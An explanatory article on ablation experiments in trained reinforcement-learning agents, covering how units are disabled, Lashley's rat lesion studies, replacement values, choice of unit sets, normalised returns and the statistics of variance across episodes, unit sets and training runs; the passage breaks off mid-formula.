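# How disabling parts of a trained agent's network reduces its performance

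## Trained agents, return and what it means to disable units

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions over many steps to achieve a goal. Examples include a program that plays a video game and a controller that moves a robot arm. Most modern agents choose their actions using an artificial neural network. Training sets the numbers inside that network without anyone deciding what each part is for. Researchers can study such a network by switching off part of it, running the agent again, and measuring how much of its performance remains, a method called ablation.

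Balancing a pole on a cart is a standard small example. The pole stands on a hinge on top of the cart, the cart runs along a short rail, and the agent can only push the cart left or right. Many times a second it receives a few numbers (typically the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing) and answers with a push. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. One run, from the starting position until time runs out or the pole falls, is an episode. At every step the environment also issues a reward, a number that the designers chose to express what they want, for instance 1 point for each step with the pole upright. The return is the total reward over an episode of $T$ steps:

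$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

If an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, an agent that never drops the pole earns 1,000, and one that drops it after 150 steps earns 150. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the return. Some agents are instead produced by simulated evolution, which keeps the best-scoring controllers and varies them. An ablation experiment begins after either process has finished. The agent with nothing disabled is the intact agent, and its return is the baseline.

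The policy network consists of units, or artificial neurons, which stand in layers. A unit takes the numbers coming from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the unit's activation, which the next layer takes as input. The last layer produces the push. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained policy networks to control carts and pendulums. These networks had 400 units in the first hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and 300 in the second.

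To disable a unit, the experimenter holds its activation $a$ at zero on every step, whatever the inputs are, without changing the weights or retraining the network. Suppose the activation would have been 0.8 and the connection to a unit in the next layer has a weight of 0.5. The disabled unit then adds nothing to the next unit's sum, instead of 0.4. Disabling a unit has no effect on steps where its activation would have been zero anyway. For example, if a unit only becomes active when the pole leans far to the left, disabling it has no effect in an episode where the pole never leans that way.

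An agent's actions affect its later inputs, unlike the labels of a network that classifies photographs. If an agent is balancing a pole on a cart, a slightly wrong push leaves the pole in a slightly worse position, and the damaged network has to act from there. Later pushes may correct the error, or the error may grow until the pole falls. The change in a single action is therefore a poor guide to how much return the agent loses over an episode.

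Ablation severity is the amount disabled, usually given as a fraction, which is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a fraction of. In the networks just described, 30% of the first hidden layer is 120 units, or about 17% of the 700 hidden units.

### Disabling, retraining and pruning

*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) credits Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, with bringing the word "ablation" into the study of technical systems. Newell's idea was to remove a component and observe how performance changes, since even the builders of a complex system often do not know what each part contributes. Applied to a trained network, the method shows what that particular network depends on after training.

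Most machine-learning papers use "ablation" to mean testing a system's design rather than disabling parts of a trained network. Researchers propose a system with a new component, train another version from scratch without it, and compare the two to see whether the component was worth including.

Removing part of a network before training and damaging it after training can lead to opposite conclusions about how much that part matters. DETR is a network that finds objects in photographs and draws boxes around them. Its encoder builds a description of the image, and its decoder turns that description into boxes. When DETR's designers left out the whole encoder before training, average precision fell by 3.9 percentage points, while taking predictions from the first block of the decoder instead of the last lowered it by 8.2. From results like these, Hütten and colleagues expected a trained DETR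 to be most sensitive to damage in the decoder's attention layers, which combine information from different positions, and least sensitive to damage in the encoder's. They then set randomly chosen weights to zero in the trained network. When they did this to half the weights in the encoder component they targeted, the score for box placement fell by 39 points from a baseline of about 70, the largest loss for any component they tried. Damage to one of the decoder's two kinds of attention had almost no effect.

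The two experiments used different scores and removed different amounts of the network, so 3.9 and 39 cannot be compared directly. The ranking reversed, probably because training without an encoder shifts its work to the remaining layers, whereas a network with parts disabled after training is not trained further and cannot adapt in this way.

Pruning also sets weights to zero or deletes units, but its aim is to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Engineers want to remove as much as they can while the network still does its task, so they look for the parts whose loss will hurt performance least, and they often retrain the network afterwards to recover performance. Hütten and colleagues conclude that this difference in aims rules out meaningful comparison between pruning and ablation. That seems too strict when the network isn't retrained. For example, pruning a robot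 policy to several levels of sparsity (the fraction of weights set to zero) also shows how much damage each level does. But pruning selects weights to limit that damage, so even if it can remove half the weights without reducing performance, removing a random half may still ruin the agent.

### Lashley's rats

Long before artificial networks existed, biologists were removing parts of trained animals' brains and arguing about whether the brain works as a whole or has a separate place for each function. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* traces the view that it works as a whole back to Pierre Flourens in 1824. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, in 1902 the American psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz trained cats to escape from a box before he operated on them, so that he could test how an operation affected one specific learned skill. Removing frontal cortex (part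 of the brain's outer layer) abolished the skill and removing cortex elsewhere did not, but some of the cats with frontal injuries quickly learned it again.

Karl Lashley learned the surgery from Franz and took the work much further with rats. In experiments described in his 1929 book, *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*, he removed varying amounts of cortex and counted the rats' errors in mazes with one, three or eight blind alleys. Lashley and Wiley's *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* reports that the correlation between the amount removed and the errors made while learning was 0.30 for the simplest maze, 0.65 for the middle one and 0.86 for the hardest (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The location of the injury seemed to make little difference.

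Lashley drew two principles from this. Mass action means that the efficiency of a complex function falls in proportion to the extent of the injury. Equipotentiality means that any intact part of a functional area can do what the destroyed parts did. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) wrote that the loss of learned habits was proportional to the injury and, "within wide limits, independent of the location of the injury". He took this as evidence against any theory in which particular cells, or particular connections between cells, hold particular memories. Liggieri (2026), in *The Influence of "Background Theories"*, describes refuting localised memory as a main aim of Lashley's research.

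He did not claim that this holds for every ability. Of 22 correlations that Lashley and Wiley collected from earlier studies, 13 were above 0.50 but six were close to zero. Pattern vision was among the six, and its loss depended on a critical area rather than on the total amount removed.

The three maze correlations above come from rats that learned the maze after the operation, which is closer to training a damaged network than to damaging a trained one. The proper counterpart to disabling units in a trained agent is a rat that learns the maze, loses cortex and then runs the maze again. The evidence for mass action is weaker in tests of this kind. Gruevska (2022), in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, describes one such experiment with 19 rats that lost between 14 and 50% of their cortex. For this sort of test, Lashley and Wiley give a correlation of 0.51 in the maze with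 eight blind alleys and 0.00 in the maze with one.

Some of the 1929 results did not survive Lashley's own larger retest. Lashley and Wiley trained 127 operated rats and 60 normal ones, nearly all of which ran a common maze with eight blind alleys. Errors rose with the amount removed, but not in proportion to it. The best-fitting curve of the form they tried was

$$E = 38.39\,e^{0.0698L}$$

where $E$ is the number of errors and $L$ the percentage of cortex removed. This gives about 38 errors for an intact rat, 155 at 20% and 626 at 40%, a doubling for every further ten per cent or so. Earlier data had hinted at a threshold near 15 to 20%, below which injuries did little, and the larger sample showed no sign of one.

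Lashley and Wiley attached no significance to the exact form of the curve, and their other measurements support this, since the same rats show an accelerating loss or a fairly steady one depending on what the experimenter counts. The average number of practice runs in the same maze rose from 27 for normal rats to 34, 48, 65 and 84 as the injury grew in steps of ten per cent, which looks much closer to a straight line. Training stopped at 100 runs, however, which flattens the upper end.

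The retest gave weaker support to equipotentiality. Lashley and Wiley selected rats whose injuries lay almost entirely within one area and averaged about 16% of the cortex. Rats with injuries to the motor, visual or body-sense areas averaged between about 154 and 173 errors, those with injuries to the auditory area averaged 92, and normal rats averaged 33. Lashley and Wiley called their data inconclusive on whether the areas were exactly equivalent. Individual rats also differed widely. Two that had each lost about 19% of their cortex made 14 and 427 errors after the first run, and neither the location nor the depth of the injuries explained such cases in general.

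The retest also did not confirm that brain injury makes hard mazes disproportionately harder. In 1929, the difficulty ratios of the three mazes were 1 to 2.2 to 6.5 for normal rats and 1 to 3.5 to 20.6 for injured ones. When Lashley and Wiley used mazes that differed only in the number of identical blind alleys, the ratios for the two groups were nearly the same. They left open whether the effect would reappear with tasks that differ in kind.

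Frederik Buytendijk, a Dutch physiologist, objected to the method itself. As Gruevska recounts, he repeated the experiments in 1931 and argued that in such a small brain the hot instrument destroyed tissue beyond the visible wound, so nobody knew the true size of an injury. All the rats he operated on moved less precisely, and they were either far more or far less sensitive to noise than normal. A bad maze score might therefore reflect clumsiness or agitation as well as lost memory, and he thought it did not measure intelligence at all.

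His complaint about imprecise injuries does not apply to an artificial network. The experimenter can set one unit's activation to zero without changing any other setting, then switch the unit back on and try a different one in the same agent. His complaint about the score still applies. A pole-balancing agent that loses half its return may have stopped responding to a leaning pole, or it may still balance the pole well but run the cart off the end of the rail.

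Even a clear finding that the location of an injury does not matter would have more than one possible explanation. W. W. Norton's account mentions that a rat in a maze uses smell, touch, hearing and sight, so many local memories in different areas could support one habit, and a larger injury would destroy more of them. Another proposal is that the brain stores memories redundantly, with copies in several places, so losing one copy has little effect. Under both explanations, mass action arises from parts that have quite specific functions. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* relates that Sperry, who worked under Lashley for five years, believed individual neurons and connections had such specific functions. Lashley, by contrast, speculated that one could slice off the cortex, turn it through 180 degrees, and find behaviour hardly disturbed.

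Two questions from this history also apply to artificial agents: how much ability is lost when a given amount of the network is removed, and does it matter which part is removed? Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin studied both in *Who Does What?*, using small networks produced by simulated evolution to find food and navigate. They compared each damaged network with the intact one, and they defined equipotentiality as every neuron contributing the same amount to the task, which can be checked by calculation. At the opposite extreme, a single neuron makes the entire contribution.

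Which units an agent relies on affects how to interpret the performance it loses when some are disabled. If all units contribute equally, two ablations of the same size should reduce performance by about the same amount, and one curve of performance against the number of disabled units describes the agent well. If performance depends entirely on one unit out of a hundred, disabling ten at random has a 90% chance of having no effect and a 10% chance of eliminating all performance. The average loss is then 10%, although each ablation causes a loss of either 0% or 100%.

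## Choosing which units to disable, how many and by what method

Every ablation experiment requires choosing which units to disable, how many, and what value the next layer receives in place of their outputs. Each choice can change the measured drop in performance, even when the agent and the task stay the same.

### Zero and its alternatives

Meyes and colleagues held disabled units at zero in all their control agents. This is the simplest replacement, but the next layer processes a zero like any other input, even though it may never have received that input in training. Suppose a unit's activation $a$ always lies between 4 and 6 in the intact agent, and a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0,\;0.5a - 1.5)$. The second unit's output then normally lies between 0.5 and 1.5. With $a$ held at zero, its sum is −1.5 and it stays off at every step, so the experimenter has disabled two units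 but counted only one. Holding $a$ at its average of 5 also removes all information about how $a$ varies, but the second unit stays on, with a constant output of 1.0.

Most research on this problem concerns language models, in which experimenters often disable components larger than single units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for such a component. According to *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a zero that is highly unusual for a component can act as a strong signal to the parts of the network that receive it.

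*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) splits the harm into two parts. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the current input. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or may combine with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. An experimenter who wants to know what a unit contributes wants to measure only deletion, but the score reflects both.

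There are several alternatives to setting a unit's activation to zero. Mean ablation holds it at its average over a reference set of inputs, which for an agent could be all the steps of some episodes played with the intact network. Resample ablation replaces it with the value the unit had on another input, such as a different step. Random noise can also be added to the activation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) scaled the noise to each unit's variance, so that a unit whose activation varied little received little noise. A small amount of noise obscures the unit's information without removing it, because the original signal is still present.

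Mean and resample ablation also leave something in place. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they remove information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. If a unit outputs 5 on every step, mean ablation has no effect on it, while zeroing it may ruin the agent. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, puts the difference into a formula for a simplified network. Let $\alpha(x)$ be a component's strength on input $x$, and $\beta$ its effect on the decision score per unit of strength. Then, on input $x_B$,

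$$\text{removing it: } -\beta\,\alpha(x_B) \qquad\qquad \text{substituting its value from } x_A\text{: } \beta\,[\alpha(x_A)-\alpha(x_B)]$$

The change from removal depends on the component's strength on the original input, while the change from substitution depends on how much that strength differs between the two inputs. Either change can be larger. With $\beta = 1$, if the strength is 5.0 on the original input and 5.2 on the other, removal gives a change of −5.0 and substitution gives 0.2. If the strengths are −3 and 3, the changes are 3 and 6.

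To reduce spoofing as far as possible, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage on average. No replacement that ignores the current input can do better, because the average damage from random values is an average of the damage from each constant. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences in which it has to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. On this measure, nearly nine tenths of the typical harm from zeroing came from spoofing. These figures come from one task in one small language model, and the proportions could be quite different in a control agent.

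Setting a unit's output to zero sometimes does less damage than setting it to the unit's mean. Morcos and colleagues found a significant difference in this direction when they disabled growing numbers of units in networks that classify small photographs. This is probably because their units, like those of the control agents, replace negative sums with zero. If such a unit outputs zero for 90% of inputs and 5 for the rest, its mean is 0.5, which it never outputs, while zero is its most common output.

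In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama tried holding each neuron at its most frequent value, which they call peak ablation. They disabled a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a language model that predicted the next word fragment correctly 60% of the time when intact. Accuracy fell to 51% with peak ablation, 50% when the neurons were held at their mean and 48% when they were set to zero. Three kinds of resampling reduced it further, to between 18 and 27%. The ranking of methods changed with the model and the share of neurons disabled. With 90% disabled in another model, RoBERTa, accuracy was 11% when the neurons were set to zero and 6% with peak ablation.

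Resampling does so badly, even though it uses values that the network really produced, because values that are normal individually can form an abnormal combination. For example, if the joint activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1, the points (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) are both inside it. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves for a simple setting that such swaps must eventually produce abnormal states, and finds similar departures with three popular methods in real networks. Not every departure is harmful, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides test cases with known answers for methods that try to detect the harmful ones.

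### How normalisation spreads the disturbance

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which keep activations within a steady range. Layer normalisation, which Meyes and colleagues used in both hidden layers, subtracts the average of all the values in a layer and divides by their standard deviation. Each normalised value therefore depends on every unit in the layer. For example, four units with values 4, 2, 2 and 0 have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so their normalised values are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the experimenter sets the first value to zero, the average and the standard deviation both become 1, and the normalised values become −1, 1, 1 and −1. The two middle units' normalised values have risen from 0 to 1, even though the experimenter changed only the first unit.

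The effect of disabling a unit depends on where the experimenter intervenes. Zeroing a unit after its layer's normalisation leaves the other units in that layer unchanged, and the disturbance spreads only at the next normalisation.

In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, components add their outputs to a shared total that later components read. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason why zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can still disrupt relevant ones later in the network. The reduced networks in that work had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

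Khemais analyses one step of this process: an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, followed by a normalisation and a feed-forward layer. Removing the head alters the feed-forward layer's output even if the experimenter leaves that layer alone. To a first approximation, the change is

$$-\,Dg(r)\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is what the head would have added to the total, $r$ is the total before the removal, and $Dg(r)$ is the rate at which the normalisation and the feed-forward layer together respond to changes in it. The error of the approximation grows at most with the square of $\eta$. In 39 ablations of small transformers trained on an artificial task, a model that ignored this interaction predicted the damaged network less well the larger the interaction was (a rank correlation of −0.83).

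### What the fraction counts

The table compares several ways of disabling 30% or more of the control networks, which have hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. With an assumed four inputs and one output, each network has 121,900 weights. A weight counts as silenced if the unit at either end is disabled.

| Units disabled | Number | Share of hidden units | Share of weights silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
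| 30% of the first layer | 120 | 17% | 30% |
| 30% of the second layer | 90 | 13% | 30% |
| 30% of each layer | 210 | 30% | 51% |
| 210 units, all in the second layer | 210 | 30% | 69% |

The same share of hidden units is disabled in the last two rows, but in the final row 70% of the second layer is disabled and the first is left intact. In the third row, about half the weights between the layers are disabled because a connection works only if the units at both ends do. That leaves 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the connections working.

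Setting a random 30% of the weights to zero damages the network differently. Each unit in the second layer loses about 120 of its 400 inputs, but probably no unit becomes completely inactive.

Published curves also differ in which units their percentages count. Morcos and colleagues disabled units from every layer in a small network for handwritten digits, but only from the last three layers in their larger networks. One of these has 11 layers and 2,816 feature maps, 1,536 of them in the last three layers. (A feature map is the output of one channel of a convolutional layer, and counts here as one unit.) Disabling half of the units available for ablation therefore removes 768 maps, or 27% of the network's total, and disabling all of them leaves 45% of the maps working. The percentages in Pochinkov and colleagues' study likewise refer only to attention neurons.

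### Random subsets

An experimenter who wants to know how much performance falls on average at a given severity of damage would naturally disable a random subset of units. One method is to disable each unit independently with a set probability. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues did this with a hand-built network of ten neurons, which has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns of damage. They fitted their model to 64 of these, some drawn with a probability of up to 20% per neuron and others with more than 90%. The number of disabled neurons varies from draw to draw. At 20% it averages two, but about one draw in nine disables none.

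Another method disables units cumulatively in a random order, so each ordering produces a full performance curve. Morcos and colleagues repeated this with ten orderings per network. The points on a curve are not independent, because each set of disabled units contains all the earlier ones. If an essential unit comes early in the order, performance is low at every later point. Using more orderings is therefore more useful than taking finer steps along a single one.

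The random choice of which units to disable can affect performance more than the choice of replacement value. When Pochinkov and colleagues disabled half the attention neurons in an image classifier, accuracy fell from 80% to about 48% whether the replacement value was zero, the mean or the peak. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the three replacement values, while the spread across three random selections of neurons was between 2.5 and 5.4 points.

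### Sliding windows

Meyes and colleagues chose adjacent units instead. They disabled a block of neighbouring units for a whole episode, moved the block along by ten units for the next test, and continued across the layer. They did this for 13 block sizes between 5 and 90% of a layer. For a layer of $N$ units, a window of $w$ units and a step of $s$, the number of complete windows is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-w}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

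where the brackets mean rounding down. With $N = 300$, $w = 15$ and $s = 10$ this gives 29, as Meyes and colleagues state. The last of these windows ends five units short of the edge, so the scan never disables those five.

The formula gives 39 windows of 20 units in the 400-unit layer, but Meyes and colleagues again give 29. The windows they single out in that test, units 100 to 119 and 270 to 289, are 20 units wide. The 29 may be a mistake, as it is also the correct count for 120-unit windows in the same layer. If the scan did stop after 29 steps, the last 100 units were never disabled.

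Adjacent units in a fully connected layer are no more closely related than distant ones, because every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Shuffling the units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, would leave the network's actions unchanged. Disabling a window of adjacent units therefore removes an arbitrary subset, whereas a surgical injury to one region of a rat's cortex damages neighbouring cells, which tend to work together.

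The windows also overlap, so their results are not independent samples. Neighbouring 20-unit windows share ten units, and neighbouring 120-unit windows share 110. At most three of the 29 large windows fit into a layer of 400 units without overlapping. At 90% severity there are only five windows, and all five disable the same 320 units in the middle. Results may vary little between such tests because each one disables nearly the same units.

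The scan also covers only 29 of the about $8 \times 10^{24}$ ways to choose 15 units out of 300. If an agent fails only when it loses both unit 4 and unit 250, no 15-unit window will reveal this. Shuffling the units and scanning again would test new combinations, but drawing new random subsets is a simpler way to do so.

### Ranked orders

An experimenter can also rank the units by importance and disable either the most or the least important first. The two orders may produce very different curves for the same network. Suppose ten units in a layer of 100 each supply a tenth of the agent's return, the other 90 supply nothing, and losses add up. The table gives the return that remains.

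| Share of the layer disabled | Random order, on average | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 0% | 50% |

If all 100 units supplied 1% each, the random column would stay the same, and the two ranked columns would match it. As long as losses add up, the average random curve is the same whether a layer depends on a few units or on all of them equally, but the gap between the ranked curves shows which is the case.

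When units are disabled in ranked order, the resulting performance curve depends on the ranking. The obvious method is to disable each unit alone and sort by the drop in performance, but this misses units that can stand in for one another. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues propose ordering removals by contribution values, which they estimate from many combined removals. Ranking units by class selectivity, meaning how much more strongly a unit responds to one kind of image than to the others, is a plausible shortcut that can fail badly. Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity with the damage from disabling each unit and found a rank correlation of 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in a network for small photographs. In the second network, disabling the most selective units first would have started with those that tended to matter least.

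A size-matched control guards against reading too much into a ranking. The experimenter disables the same number of randomly chosen units, preferably many times and in the same layers, and compares the drops in performance. In the example above, disabling the ten top-ranked units eliminated the agent's entire return, while disabling ten random ones reduced it by 10% on average. If disabling ten random units had also eliminated the entire return, the result would reflect the number of units disabled and would not support the ranking.

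## Scoring the ability that remains

A damaged agent's return is hard to interpret without two reference points: the return of the intact agent, and the return of a player without the trained ability, called the floor. The normalised return places the damaged agent on the scale between them:

$$P = \frac{R_{\text{ablated}} - R_{\text{floor}}}{R_{\text{intact}} - R_{\text{floor}}}$$

Each $R$ is an average over episodes. $P$ is 1 if the ablation leaves performance unchanged, and 0 if the damaged agent does no better than the floor.

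Dividing the damaged return by the intact one is misleading when returns are negative. Meyes and colleagues report an intact return of −275.87 on one of their pendulum tasks, where the environment only gives penalties. A damaged agent with a return of −551.74 would have a ratio of 2, suggesting an improvement even though it collected twice the penalties.

### The choice of floor

The choice of floor can change how much ability appears to remain after the same ablation. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small evolved network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network averaged 337, and a player choosing random actions scores 148. They also measured two control networks, whose scores could serve as floors too. The table shows how much ability remains with each floor if a damaged network scores 200 (an invented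 value).

| Floor | Score of the floor | Ability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero points | 0 | 59% |
| The network with its weights shuffled | 129 | 34% |
| Random actions | 148 | 28% |
| The trained network, fed noise instead of the game | 175 | 15% |

With a floor of zero, points that random button presses would earn count as ability. The network fed noise still has its trained weights, so it may favour certain actions. Using its score as the floor therefore credits the agent only with what it gains from seeing the game. Random play is a sensible default because it doesn't depend on the agent, which makes different agents easier to compare.

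In some games, however, repeating a single action scores higher than random play. Norton (2026) notes in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, pressing "up" on every frame earns about 65% of the optimal reward. If an ablation cuts an optimal agent's return to 80% of its original value, the agent keeps 80% of its ability when the floor is zero, but only 43% when the floor is the score from always pressing "up". In games like this, the floor should be the score of the best fixed action.

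Meyes and colleagues rescale the returns in each environment so that the minimum is 0 and the intact network's return is 1. It is unclear whether the minimum is the lowest possible return or the lowest they observed. If it is the lowest observed, the worst ablation automatically scores 0, and adding an ablation with an even lower return would raise the normalised returns of the others.

The normalised return can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If random play is scored as 0, the network with shuffled weights scores −0.1. Replacing negative scores with 0 would bias the average upwards. For example, suppose an agent with no ability left scores −0.1 in half its tests and 0.1 in the other half. Its average is 0, but replacing the negative scores would raise it to 0.05.

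The intact agent's return needs to be measured as carefully as the floor. Fakhar and Hilgetag chose their network because its score of 1,300 was the best among 32 candidates, but its average over many games was only 337. With 1,300 as the baseline, the undamaged network would have appeared to keep only 16% of its ability. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which describes an automated search for learning algorithms, reports a milder version of this bias. On 7 of 9 tasks, the winning programs scored lower when retested than they had during selection. The intact agent should therefore play fresh episodes under the same conditions as the damaged one.

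A normalised return of 1 also doesn't mean the agent is good at its task. People average 1,652 points in Space Invaders, so the intact network's score was only 13% of the way from random play to the human average.

### Summarising a loss curve

A loss curve plots normalised return against ablation severity. Take an invented agent that scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with 0, 10, 30 and 50% of a layer disabled. The area under the curve, divided by the range of severities, gives the average ability over that range. With straight lines between the points, this is

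$$\frac{10 \times 0.95 + 20 \times 0.75 + 20 \times 0.40}{50} = 0.65$$

The plain average of the four scores, 0.675, does not account for the uneven spacing of the severities. In the experiment by Meyes and colleagues, for example, seven of the 13 block sizes disable a third of the layer or less, so an unweighted average over the sizes would mostly describe small ablations.

The area also depends on where the curve stops. If the invented agent's score fell steadily from 0.2 to 0 between 50% and 100%, its average over the whole layer would be 0.375. Two areas are therefore comparable only if their curves cover the same range.

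The half-loss severity is the point where the curve first falls to 0.5. In the example, this is 35%, a quarter of the way from 30% to 50%. If a curve never falls that far, the half-loss severity should be reported as above the highest severity tested, such as "above 50%". It also depends on the choice of floor. In Space Invaders, an agent has lost half its ability when its score falls to 168.5 if the floor is zero, but already at 242.5 if the floor is random play.

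Neither number shows whether the ability is lost gradually or suddenly. An agent that scores 1 until 32.5% of the layer is disabled, and 0 from then on, averages 0.65 between 0 and 50%, the same as the agent that declines gradually. Its half-loss severity is 32.5%, close to the gradual agent's 35%. Telling the two agents apart requires the curve itself or an additional number, such as the severity at which a tenth of the ability is gone.

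The worst case at each severity is the lowest score among the unit sets that the experimenter tried, so it tends to fall as more sets are tried. If 2% of all sets of a given size ruin the agent, ten random sets have an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and 100 have an 87% chance. The sliding-window scan by Meyes and colleagues has fewer positions for larger blocks (29 at 5% of the 300-unit layer, but only four at 90%), so the worst cases at those two severities are not directly comparable. A fixed percentile, such as the score that 90% of sets exceed, depends less on the number of sets tried.

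Some sets of units may ruin the agent when disabled even if testing finds none. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, to estimate how often training succeeds. With no successes in 50 runs, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0 to 7.1%. Similarly, if disabling each of 50 random sets of the same size never ruins the agent, up to about 7% of all sets of that size might still ruin it.

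The set of units whose ablation lowered the score most also needs a second test on new episodes. It ranked last partly because its units matter and perhaps partly because its episodes were unlucky. Similarly, lucky episodes can make ablating the top-ranked set appear to improve performance.

### Episodes, unit sets and training runs

Three kinds of chance affect an ablation score. Episodes start from different positions and may contain random events, so the same damaged agent gets different returns. Disabling different sets of units does different amounts of damage, even when the sets are the same size. Training the agent again from another random starting point produces another network, which may rely on its units differently. Norton trained three agents to play Pong using the same procedure and found that they used 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 units in one layer.

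More episodes reduce only the chance that comes from episodes. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a formula for separating the effects of training runs, test maps and evaluation noise, which carries over to ablation if unit sets take the place of maps. For $A$ agents, $U$ random unit sets per agent and $E$ episodes per set, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar P) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{A} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{set}}}{AU} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{AUE}$$

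Reveron-Fonseca's formula has an extra term for maps that are hard for every agent. It doesn't need a similar term for unit sets, because unit 12 in one trained network has no particular relation to unit 12 in another. The formula assumes that the experimenter knows the floor and the intact returns exactly.

For example, let the standard deviation be 0.1 between training runs, 0.2 between unit sets and 0.3 between episodes. The table compares four ways to allocate 1,000 episodes. The standard error is the square root of the variance above.

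| Agents | Unit sets per agent | Episodes per set | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.04 |

With a single agent, the standard error stays at about 0.10 however many unit sets the experimenter tries. If the claim concerns only that agent, the first term of the formula drops out and the second row has a standard error of 0.02. That smaller error applies only to the network tested, and the experiment doesn't show what another training run would produce.

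This limits what published ablation results can support. Meyes and colleagues trained one agent per task, which they name as a limitation. Fakhar and Hilgetag collected 512 scores for each single ablation, each averaged over 16 games, but all from one evolved network. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), on training language models with random rewards, makes the same distinction between 200 evaluation questions and 200 independent training runs.

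The size of each component depends on the score and has to be measured. Reveron-Fonseca trained 60 small agents to find and pick up a red ball on a grid, half of them with a memory and half without. He then had each finished agent play the test maps three more times with its weights unchanged. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between training runs for the agents with a memory and 37% for those without. All of these agents were undamaged, and ablation might change the proportions.

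A yes-or-no verdict was much less reliable. Reveron-Fonseca counted the task as learned if an agent's success rate passed a threshold twice in a row, and 76% of the variance in this verdict was evaluation noise. Replaying the same saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with a memory. Recording only whether a damaged agent "fails" will cause the same problem whenever many scores lie near the threshold.

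### Why the mean needs its distribution

In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. One program in *RLDISCOVER* reached the top in eight of ten training runs, with a return of about −130, and failed in the other two, scoring exactly −200. The mean of −144.9 is not typical of either group. An earlier test with three runs happened to include two failures and gave a mean of −178.6.

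Ablation can split scores into a high group and a low group, because a damaged agent often either recovers from its errors or fails completely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends plotting the share of runs that score above each value. An ablation experiment can plot the share of disabled unit sets that leave the agent with a normalised return above each value. At 30% severity, the plot might show that the agent keeps a return above 0.9 with 80% of the sets and below 0.1 with the rest, while the mean alone would suggest moderate damage.

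Agarwal and colleagues also recommend comparing algorithms over many games by the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This keeps a few extreme runs from dominating the result, but it is the wrong choice for an ablation experiment meant to find rare failures. If 20% of unit sets ruin an agent and the others do no harm, the interquartile mean is 1.0, because all the failures are in the discarded bottom quarter. The ordinary mean is 0.8.

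Their optimality gap is more useful here. It measures how far scores fall short of a target on average, without letting scores above the target make up for those below. Suppose the target is the intact agent's score of 1. If disabling one set of units leaves a score of 1.2 and disabling another leaves 0.8, the mean is 1.0 and the optimality gap is 0.1.

### Intervals and the number of runs

*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that the standard deviation describes how much runs differ, while a 95% confidence interval describes the uncertainty of their mean. Adding runs narrows the interval but doesn't make the runs more alike. A graph with error bars should state which of the two the bars show and whether they cover episodes, unit sets or training runs.

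For a mean over $n$ independently trained agents, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the interval

$$\bar P \pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

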